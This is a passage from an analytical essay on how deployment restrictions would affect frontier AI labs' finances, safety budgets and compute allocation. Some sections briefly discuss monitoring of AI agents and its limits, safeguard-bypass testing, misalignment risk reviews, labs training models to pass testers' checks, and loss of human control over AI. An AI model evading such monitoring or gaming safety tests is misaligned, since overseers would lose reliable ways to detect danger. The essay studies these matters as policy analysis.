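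Anthropic then completed its share offering on November 19. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported proceeds of $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by going public. At the offer price of $83, that implies sales of about 980 million shares. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a planned offering of 825 million shares, only 3 percent of them sold by existing shareholders. If that proportion held, nearly all the money went to the company.

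This money must be weighed against enormous commitments to buy compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) breaks down the total by date.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash on hand, October prospectus | about 131 |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit, September 30 | 146.6 |
| Proceeds of the November share offering | 81.3 |
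| Purchase and lease commitments, total | 895.4 |
| Commitments for periods through 2030 | 447.5 |
| Commitments due in the 12 months after September 30 | 69.8 |
| Commitments Anthropic can end, or that depend on conditions not yet met | 213.8 |
| Further compute deals with no fixed dollar amount | 150–175 |

Anthropic's commitments have grown much faster than its reserves. Its purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to estimate its sales well ahead. A restriction imposed today would reduce revenue that Anthropic was counting on when it signed contracts in 2025.

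### The $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter. EconoTimes attributed $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Those changes don't use up cash, so the loss doesn't imply that the reserves will run out within two years.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Until then, the company may have to record the note as a debt that grows as its shares rise in value. For example, suppose an investor lends $1 billion through a note that converts into 1 percent of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value rises to $300 billion, that 1 percent is worth $3 billion. The company then records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nobody and has just as much cash for research. Its other shareholders do bear a real cost, because the lender can get $3 billion of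 shares for $1 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributed $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss to the same kind of change in value. These losses grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more, which suggests easier financing. If a severe restriction lowered the company's value while the notes were still outstanding, Anthropic would book an accounting gain even as its actual finances got worse. Operating results and cash flow are better guides to what it can spend.

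### How long each lab could go without sales

Anthropic could easily absorb three months of restricted sales. Its reserves after the share offering were probably a little over $200 billion. At its third-quarter revenue rate, a restriction that removed 30 percent of revenue, the highest fraction considered for the June suspension, would cost it about $5 billion over three months. Losing all sales for three months would cost $17 billion, or about 8 percent of the reserves.

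Anthropic could probably also absorb a year of lost revenue. Losing 30 percent of its revenue for a year would cost about $20 billion. With no sales at all, it would owe $69.8 billion under its commitments, plus staff pay and other bills. If those bills came to $20 billion, which is only a guess, it would have roughly $120 billion left at the end of the year.

A second year without sales would be far more dangerous because the commitments rise. If the $69.8 billion is part of the $447.5 billion that Anthropic has committed through 2030, the remaining payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027. A year of those payments would use up nearly all the capital left. It is also about 70 percent more than Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs fast growth to meet its contracts. A restriction that stops growth for a year could therefore do more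 harm than the lost sales alone.

OpenAI looks somewhat more dependent on investors. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in. In March, OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion and put its revenue at about $2 billion a month. At that rate, a quarter without sales would cost it about $6 billion in revenue, which the new capital could cover several times over.

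A year-long restriction would cost OpenAI $24 billion at the same rate, on top of its existing losses. It could probably cover that too if investors paid everything they had promised. But Amazon had made $35 billion of its $50 billion contribution conditional, and investors may pay more slowly or attach new terms when a lab can't sell its main product. OpenAI's sales and costs have probably both grown a good deal since March, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

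Google DeepMind has the safest position because its parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising. Alphabet reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, nearly twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Alphabet could pay for DeepMind's research through a year-long ban on new Gemini models and remain very profitable, provided the ban didn't affect the models already used in Google Search.

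A parent company that could replace a lab's lost revenue might not choose to. In *Cash Flow and Investment: Evidence from Internal Capital Markets* (1997), Owen Lamont studied oil companies that also owned unrelated businesses. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, these companies cut investment in their other businesses too, compared with other firms in the same industries. The prospects of a company's chemical plant or department store had not changed much, so the parent probably cut investment because it had less cash. DeepMind may similarly be better protected against a restriction on its models than against a slump in Alphabet's advertising business. The study avoids part of Kaplan and Zingales's objection because the fall in cash came from outside the businesses whose investment Lamont measured.

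Alphabet also has a stake as a supplier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for compute, including about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. All three also resell Anthropic's models. They would lose income if a restriction pushed Anthropic into default, which gives them a reason to lend it money or let it pay late. Amazon also holds an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Google, however, would gain as a competitor if Anthropic shrank.

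### How restrictions affect what investors pay

Most of the reserves came from investors, who might pay less for shares in a lab that the government can shut out of its market. Sales lost in a short suspension barely affect a lab's value. The June loss was about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion. Expected future restrictions affect that value much more, especially for a company with high fixed costs.

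A lab with $100 of revenue and a profit margin of 15 percent has $85 of costs. If investors expect review periods to permanently remove 5 percent of its sales while its costs stay the same, they will expect its profit to fall by a third, from $15 to $10. Investors in frontier labs expect margins to rise, so the share price would probably fall by less than a third, but still by well over 5 percent.

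Anthropic's valuation nonetheless rose after both of its disputes with the government. Investors valued it at $380 billion in February 2026, two weeks before the first action in the Pentagon dispute, and at $965 billion in May. Its IPO pricing in November, after the June suspension, valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The planned range had been $70 to $78 a share.

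Anthropic's revenue grew quickly over the same months, so it is fairer to compare the valuations relative to revenue. The May valuation was about 21 times the annual run rate Anthropic reported that month, and the November valuation was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. By this measure, the June suspension did not visibly lower the price investors paid. But sales had probably risen again by November, which would put the true multiple below 22. Investors might also have paid more without the suspension, and there is no comparable unrestricted lab to check this against.

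Investors seem to react strongly to news about growth. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that Anthropic's value fell by about 4 percent in October on reports that third-quarter revenue had grown by only 45 percent. For a company worth around $1 trillion, that is a loss of $40 billion. A restriction that made investors expect a similar slowdown could reduce a lab's value by far more than it cost in sales.

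A lower valuation makes capital more expensive but doesn't necessarily make it unavailable. To raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to sell 1.3 percent of itself. At half that valuation it would have to sell 2.7 percent, and at a fifth of the original valuation, 6.7 percent. Owners would dislike giving up a larger share, but it would probably be better for them than giving up research that the company's future depends on. A lab valued at only $20 billion before the drop could not raise that much by selling a stake.

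Raising money is expensive even in good conditions. Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Selling all the shares in the offering at $97 would have raised about $14 billion more, some 60 times the estimated cost of the June suspension. Companies usually accept such a gap to make sure an offering sells, and the gap is one reason a dollar of revenue is worth more to a lab than a dollar it has to raise.

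### A market that closes

The greater danger is that investors stop buying at any reasonable price. AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. These worries did not include restrictions on releasing models, so the fall is little evidence of how investors react to them. But it shows how quickly conditions can change for a lab planning to replace lost revenue with new capital.

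Other companies could not raise money as easily. Anthropic was the only technology company still planning to go public that fall, according to KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026). It listed while US share indexes were at seven-month lows and still sold its shares above the planned price range. The best-placed lab could therefore still raise capital after a government suspension and during a sell-off. Weaker labs might not be able to, and they would need outside money sooner because they have smaller reserves.

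The timing also favored Anthropic. By November it was selling its strongest model again, with no restrictions on who could buy it. Buyers of its shares faced the risk of future restrictions, which is easier to accept than a restriction already in force. If Anthropic had tried to go public on June 20, when Fable 5 was off the market, it would have had to tell investors that it did not know when it could sell its best product again, and it might have had to postpone the offering.

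### Costs a lab cannot cut

A lab that can't raise enough money has to cut spending, and compute contracts limit where it can cut. Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts are take-or-pay, so it must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. But most of its revenue can stop on the day a model leaves the market, because it comes from services that customers pay for by use. Those services brought in 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes.

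When a lab has fixed contracts, budget cuts have to come from its other spending. Suppose a lab spends $100, of which $80 is locked into compute and $20 goes to staff and everything else. To save $10, it has to halve the $20. If it spreads that cut evenly, the money for safety staff falls by half, although the total budget falls by only a tenth. Safety teams would keep their access to compute, since the lab has to pay for it anyway, but would have fewer people to use it.

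Anthropic has more room to cut costs than this example suggests. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter was about 29 percent of its operating expenses. If it lost 30 percent of its revenue and needed correspondingly less computing power to serve customers, it could let those rentals lapse and save almost as much as it had lost. It can also end some of its long-term arrangements, or avoid them by not meeting their conditions, but the $213.8 billion total covers many years, so this may not save much in the first year.

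This flexibility will shrink. Nolan reported that Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own data centers. That will raise its profits in a normal year but leave it with less spending to cut in a year when the government holds back its models. By 2028, Anthropic might therefore be both more profitable and more exposed to a long restriction than it is now.

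Labs would find it hardest to replace lost revenue with capital if a restriction applied to all of them. When the government stopped Anthropic from selling Fable 5, investors could expect the trouble to pass or put their money into a rival. Stopping all the labs from selling for a year would leave them all needing capital at the same time and give investors a reason to doubt the whole industry. Suppliers such as Amazon would also have several customers in difficulty at once. Alphabet could still fund DeepMind from advertising, but Anthropic and OpenAI would have to rely mainly on cash they had raised before the restriction.

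## How a lab decides what to spend on safety

A lab that loses revenue could cut, protect or expand its safety work, depending on how it sets its safety budget. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from July 13 to July 20, 2026.

### What the 6 percent includes

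The 6 percent is a share of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company did not count work that makes models both safer and more capable, which might include training a model to follow instructions more reliably. It also left out the compute for safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content.

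In an early Anthropic evaluation, classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. But the classifiers also had a "meaningful compute cost" and led the model to refuse some harmless requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher might spend a month reading a model's conversations for signs of deception and use only a few chips, while a training run can occupy many thousands of chips for months. A lab could therefore give safety work 6 percent of its research compute and 20 percent of its researchers. The share of compute can also change while the safety work stays the same. If a new training run raises research compute by a fifth, a safety share of 6 percent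 falls to 5 percent. The share in one week in July may also not be typical of the year.

Safety work had a larger share, about 12 percent, of the research that AI drives. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As AI takes over more of the research, how much work a safety team does will depend less on its number of people and more on its compute.

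Anthropic chose to track compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). But outsiders would need access to verify it, and labs guard this kind of information. For example, when the independent evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

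### OpenAI's 20 percent promise and other comparisons

OpenAI made the best-known promise about a safety budget. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get compute. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

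Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its compute going to safety would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only the compute secured by July 2023. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending roughly triples each year. At that rate, 20 percent of 2023 compute spending would equal 6.7 percent of spending in 2024, 2.2 percent in 2025 and 0.7 percent in 2026. The pledge was also spread over four years, which would make each year's share smaller still.

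Staff counts from other labs are hard to compare with Anthropic's 6 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 remained. That count omits people who work on nearer-term safety, such as preventing misuse of current products. Google DeepMind's main team for severe AI risks reported the same month that it had grown 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent so far in 2024. Readers can't calculate the share of staff working on safety from these growth rates without also knowing how quickly the rest of the company grew.

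Another approach is to count what labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, dated up to 2025. It used a Gemini model to classify each one as safety work or not, based on its title. The safety share of Anthropic's output fell over time, which the analysis called the biggest surprise in the data, but Anthropic may simply have started to publish more about its products. Titles are also a crude guide, and a lab may keep some of its safety research private.

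### The share in dollars

The 6 percent can be turned into a rough sum of money. You estimates that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, and safety work used 6 percent of the research half, then

$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 = $0.3 billion

or about 1.8 percent of the quarter's revenue.

One half is probably too low an estimate of research's share of compute spending. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of that went to serving customers. If research took two thirds of the third-quarter bill, safety compute would come to $0.4 billion, or 2.4 percent of revenue. But sales rose quickly over the summer, so serving customers may have taken a larger share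 of the bill in the third quarter.

The $0.3 billion also leaves out salaries. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, every hundred researchers would add $25 million a quarter. If filters used 5 percent of the compute that serves customers, and that compute cost $3 billion, they would add another $150 million, or half of the original $0.3 billion.

A small share of a fast-growing budget can still be a lot of money. At 6 percent of its research budget, or $0.3 billion a quarter, Anthropic would spend $1.2 billion a year on safety compute. That is nearly three times the $433 million that You estimates it spent on all its compute in 2023.

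### Three ways to set the budget

A fall in revenue can affect safety spending very differently depending on how a lab sets its safety budget. Suppose a lab spends $300 million a quarter on safety work and $4.7 billion on capability research, and a restriction forces it to cut the $5 billion total by 5 percent, to $4.75 billion. The lab might give safety work a fixed share of the budget, a fixed amount, or whatever remains after capability research.

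| Rule | Safety spending before | Safety spending after | Change | Safety share of research budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 6 percent | $300 million | $285 million | −5% | 6.0% |
| Fixed cost | $300 million | $300 million | 0% | 6.3% |
| Whatever remains after capability research | $300 million | $50 million | −83% | 1.1% |

These rules differ in their elasticity, the percentage change in safety spending that follows a 1 percent change in the research budget. The elasticity is 1 for the fixed share, 0 for the fixed cost and almost 17 for the remainder. Under the remainder rule, a 6 percent budget cut would eliminate safety spending. A budget 5 percent above plan would nearly double it, but the lab would probably spend some of the extra money on capability research instead.

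Labs probably combine these rules. A legally required report costs about the same in a good year as in a bad one, while filters cost more as sales grow. Long-term research is the easiest to fund with whatever is left over, because no customer or regulator is waiting for it.

So far, the law determines only a small part of what a lab spends on safety. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that state laws that only make labs publish their safety practices are no longer enough. A lab can comply with such a law by accurately describing a modest program. Anthropic has also discussed reserving compute for safety work as one way to slow AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Reserving a fixed number of chips would protect safety work from a fall in revenue better than reserving a percentage of compute,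 which would provide fewer chips as the budget shrank.

Competition pushes labs toward the third rule. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. Managers who believe this have a strong reason to protect capability research from cuts when money is short.

Anthropic's legal form helps its directors justify safety spending that reduces profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. However, this duty doesn't set a minimum safety budget.

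### How firm a lab's own commitments are

In February 2026, while its revenue was growing rapidly, Anthropic weakened the most important safety commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public rules that tie the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could become. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* that under the old policy, if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

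*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, including that the third version of the company's policy dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied that Anthropic needed the flexibility. The new policy states that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. It also commits Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

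The old promise gave Anthropic a financial reason to invest in safety, because inadequate safeguards could have stopped it from developing its next product. The regular reports are closer to a fixed cost, because Anthropic has to produce them whatever its revenue. A bad report doesn't automatically stop it from building or selling a model.

Anthropic rewrote one of its voluntary commitments in a very good financial year, which is evidence that such commitments can weaken even when a lab has plenty of money. A deployment restriction would add financial pressure to the competitive pressure that labs already face, so it would be risky to assume that a lab will keep an expensive commitment in a bad year.

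Still, Anthropic has paid for safety in ways that its written policy did not require. Amodei lists recent decisions that cost the company money, including strong filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. A lab's leaders may therefore protect safety work without a binding promise, but outsiders can't count on it.

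Anthropic has also met at least one of its new goals early. In February it set out to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on October 6, 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had succeeded.

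Outside testing has also been voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic may have been able to refuse partly because its sales didn't depend on the institute's approval.

### How a release gate can raise safety spending

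A release gate gives a lab a reason to spend on safety if the spending makes approval more likely. A simple model shows how much. Suppose the chance of approval is

p = 1 − exp(−s/k)

Here s is what the lab spends on safety work to win approval, and k measures how hard the test is to pass. A lab that spends nothing has no chance of passing. Spending k gives it a 63 percent chance, and each further k cuts the remaining chance of failure by 63 percent, so early spending helps more than later spending.

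If release is worth V to the lab, before subtracting safety spending, its expected gain is

V × (1 − exp(−s/k)) − s

The lab should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly one dollar to the expected value of release. Taking the derivative with respect to s and setting it to zero gives

(V/k) × exp(−s/k) = 1

and solving for s gives

s = k × ln(V/k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds as long as V is greater than k. If V is k or less, even the first dollar of safety work costs more than it returns, and the lab spends nothing.

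If k is $100 million and a release is worth $2 billion, the lab does best to spend about $300 million, which gives it a 95 percent chance of approval. Investors would have good reason to fund this work, since the model has no chance of release without it. If there were no gate, the lab could sell the model at once and would not have this reason to spend.

If the release is worth only $1 billion, the lab's best level of safety spending falls to about $230 million and the chance of approval falls to 90 percent. Halving the value of release cuts safety spending by about 23 percent. Officials would weaken the incentive to spend on safety if, for example, they delayed a model until a rival had taken the lab's customers, or allowed the lab to sell an approved model only to a short list of buyers.

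Making the test harder raises the best level of spending up to a point, then lowers it. With V still at $2 billion, doubling k to $200 million raises the best spending to about $460 million. Spending peaks at about $740 million, when k is also about $740 million and the lab has only a 63 percent chance of approval. It then falls as k rises further, reaching zero when k is $2 billion. A very hard test can therefore lead a lab to give up on the model and do no safety work for it.

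Better safety methods can reduce how much a lab spends on safety. If a discovery halves k from $100 million to $50 million, the best amount to spend for a $2 billion release falls from $300 million to about $184 million, while the chance of approval rises to 97.5 percent. If the test measures safety well, this lab becomes safer even though it spends less on safety.

A ban that safety work cannot lift gives a lab no incentive to spend on safety. The chance of release is zero whatever the lab spends, so if it spends s on safety, its expected gain is −s, which is highest when s is zero. A fixed-length review whose outcome is certain also creates no incentive. The lab may still do safety work for other reasons, such as its customers' demands or its leaders' concern about the risks.

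Those other reasons also limit how much spending a gate can add. If a lab would have spent $300 million on the required work anyway, a gate that requires $300 million of it doesn't raise the lab's spending. The model also assumes that the lab knows k, which is difficult when the test is classified. A lab that can't tell which work will count might spend too little, or it might fund a wider range of work to be safe.

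Labs could create a similar incentive for themselves. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each lab agree not to cross certain capability limits until it reaches a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Progress on monitoring would then allow a more powerful and more profitable model. But the history of the Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that a lab that can change its own limit could raise it instead of doing the work, which would cost more.

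### Spending to pass a test

When a lab needs government approval to deploy a model, it has a reason to fund whatever work makes approval more likely, which may differ from the work that makes the model safer. If the required test covers only cyberattacks, studying whether the model deceives people won't help the lab get approval. The lab may also train the model to avoid the exact failures that testers look for and leave similar ones in place. In either case, the lab would report more safety spending without making the model much safer.

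METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how hard it is to judge what safety spending has achieved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the danger that the company's models would pursue aims it did not intend. The report argued that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe was low.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

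If METR is right, a regulator who approved the model because of its low risk would have made a reasonable decision but learned little about whether Anthropic's safety work was effective. The same safeguards could be inadequate for a more capable model. Approving models based on reports like Anthropic's might also reward labs for writing persuasive reports, when it would be more useful for them to develop methods that can detect the danger.

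Counts of safety activity don't show how well the safety work performs. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week and sends about 50 of them to human reviewers. The operation is large, but these figures don't show how many dangerous actions it misses. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

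Safeguards that a lab has already paid for can also fail because of simple mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Turning the filters on would probably have cost very little compared with developing them. A budget that included the full cost of the filters would not have shown that these conversations were unprotected.

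## Where computing power goes when a model cannot be sold

A lab that can't sell a model still has the chips it planned to run the model on. Labs book most of their compute a year or more ahead, so a sudden restriction lowers a lab's income but leaves most of its computing power in place. The lab can use the spare chips to serve older models, rent them to another company, or move them to capability research or safety work. A restriction can therefore leave a lab with less money but more compute for research.

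### How much compute a restriction frees

The June suspension probably freed only a little compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving paying customers. At that share, customer compute cost at most about $16.5 million a day. If the suspension idled a tenth of it for 18 days, it freed at most about $30 million of compute.

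This is much less than the estimated $232 million in lost revenue. But if the lab gave all the spare compute to safety work, that compute would be worth more than the roughly $12 million that safety work might lose in an even budget cut, though it couldn't be used to pay salaries. If safety work got only 6 percent of the spare compute, its share of Anthropic's research compute in July, it would gain compute worth less than $2 million.

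A lab would use some of the spare chips to run its older models. Anthropic reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so it could probably sell more access to those models. Renting out chips would also bring in income, if the lab's contracts allow it. But the most likely customers are other AI developers, so the chips might speed up a rival's research.

Anthropic can move chips to research fairly easily because it manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but it warns investors that leased infrastructure may prove poorly suited to its needs. An 18-day gap is long enough for extra experiments or safety tests, but a lab would struggle to plan a large training run around it. In a long restriction, the lab would let its short-term rentals lapse and lose much of the spare compute.

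### Gan's model of the split

Gan's paper considers how a regulator should divide a lab's compute among customers, capability research and safety research. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

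More compute speeds up capability research, but less than proportionally:

v = φ × √(x × K)

Here v is the pace of progress, x is capability research's share of compute, K is total compute, and φ measures how much the lab's current model helps with research. Halving x slows progress by about 29 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 4.1 months longer, because the lab has more chips by the later stages.

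The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk per month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the risk of operating models at a given level of capability for a month, k is the risk of each step to a higher level, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by ln 2, or about 0.69, halves all later risk. Slower capability research exposes people to h for more months, but it also gives safety knowledge longer to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

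Safety research has diminishing returns. Its speed, relative to the speed at a 5 percent share, is

y = ½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)

where s is safety research's share of compute. Tripling s from 5 to 15 percent makes safety knowledge grow only 37 percent faster. The first half in the formula is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab finds out by studying models already in use. A deployment restriction could reduce that kind of learning, since fewer people would be using the newest model.

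The regulator chooses the split that gives the lowest chance of catastrophe, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the lab. Gan values services by the square root of the compute behind them, so cutting the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent uses up the whole allowance:

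1 − √(35.2 / 45) ≈ 11.5 percent

Safety research can then use 14.8 percent of compute. If the lab keeps that split throughout, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent if the lab does more of the safety research early. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. Early safety knowledge reduces all later risk, and customers lose less then because the models are weaker and the lab has fewer chips. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

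### What the result assumes

These percentages follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the 75 percent figure as an example and supposes that careful regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan treated that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well.

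Gan also assumed the starting split and a tenfold rise in both research speed and service quality over the takeoff period, and assumed that the danger ends when that period does. In one variant where the danger continues, a fixed split with the same 11.5 percent loss to customers still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

The lab in the model has no aims of its own. A regulator chooses how the lab splits its compute, can see how it is used and can enforce the choice. The results therefore show what a well-informed regulator could achieve, and a profit-seeking lab might use the same chips quite differently.

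### Whether customers or capability research should give up compute

In Gan's baseline, taking a chip from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than taking one from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to grow. But it also delays the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other uses. If customers could use those chips immediately, they lose a lot from the delay.

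Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute when

√(c / 0.352) − 1 < 0.34

where c is the share of compute that customers can use after the takeoff period, and 0.352 is their share under the regulator's constant split. Solving for c gives a threshold of 63.5 percent. If customers could use 95 percent of compute afterward, they should give up compute now. If they could use only 45 percent, capability research should give up some too.

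The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra services lose value to customers, and also on how much value they are allowed to lose. If the allowed loss exceeds about 30 percent, capability research is the cheaper source of compute, even if customers could later use 95 percent of it.

Capability research also becomes the better source of extra safety compute if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute, regardless of what customers can use later. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 percent. Gan nonetheless concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. The fall from 75 to 51 percent results from taking compute from customers, which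 is not the policy Gan favors for a lab like Anthropic.

### What a lab would do without a rule

A deployment restriction takes compute away from customers, as Gan's regulator does, but lets the lab choose how to use that compute. Suppose a lab starts with Gan's 50–5–45 split and a restriction frees 10 percent of its total compute. Gan's formulas give the immediate effect of each choice.

| Use of the freed compute | Capability research | Growth of safety knowledge |
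|---|---|---|
| All to older models | no change | no change |
| All to capability research | 10% faster | no change |
| Divided 10 to 1, as research compute is now | 9% faster | 4% faster |
| Divided equally between the two kinds of research | 5% faster | 21% faster |
| All to safety research | no change | 37% faster |

A lab that kept its present priorities would mostly use the freed computing power to speed up capability research. In Gan's baseline, that raises the chance of catastrophe because stronger models arrive when safety researchers have learned less than they otherwise would have. Restricting sales could therefore protect the public from the current model but make the lab's next models more dangerous.

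Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company would give much of the freed compute to research, since it calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". Gan also infers from the unmet demand that Anthropic already turns away paying customers to keep chips for research, so it must value that research above the revenue the chips could earn.

Research compute is valuable partly because a shortage of it limits how much researchers can do. In July, METR (2026) guessed that Anthropic's research would go only twice as fast once AI made its researchers about 3.5 times as productive, because they would still need compute for experiments. If doubling both researchers' output and compute would double the pace of research, that guess implies that the pace is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.45, close to the square root Gan uses. Compute also supplies labor as AI does more of the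 research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments running in parallel.

Extra compute also improves the models themselves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both, multiplying the training compute by a given factor multiplied the length of the tasks a model could complete by a roughly constant factor.

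A lab that leaves spare chips idle, or gives them all to safety work, risks falling behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if two labs benefit equally from a new technique, a tenfold compute gap between them stays tenfold. A restricted lab has another reason to hurry, since a better next model could win back customers the lab lost while its current one was off the market.

When safety work can lift the restriction, a lab is likely to use some of its spare compute for that work. Anthropic probably did so when it had to train a filter before it could sell Fable 5 again. But the filter was a narrow task, and once it worked, extra chips would not have brought the model back sooner.

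### Models kept inside the lab

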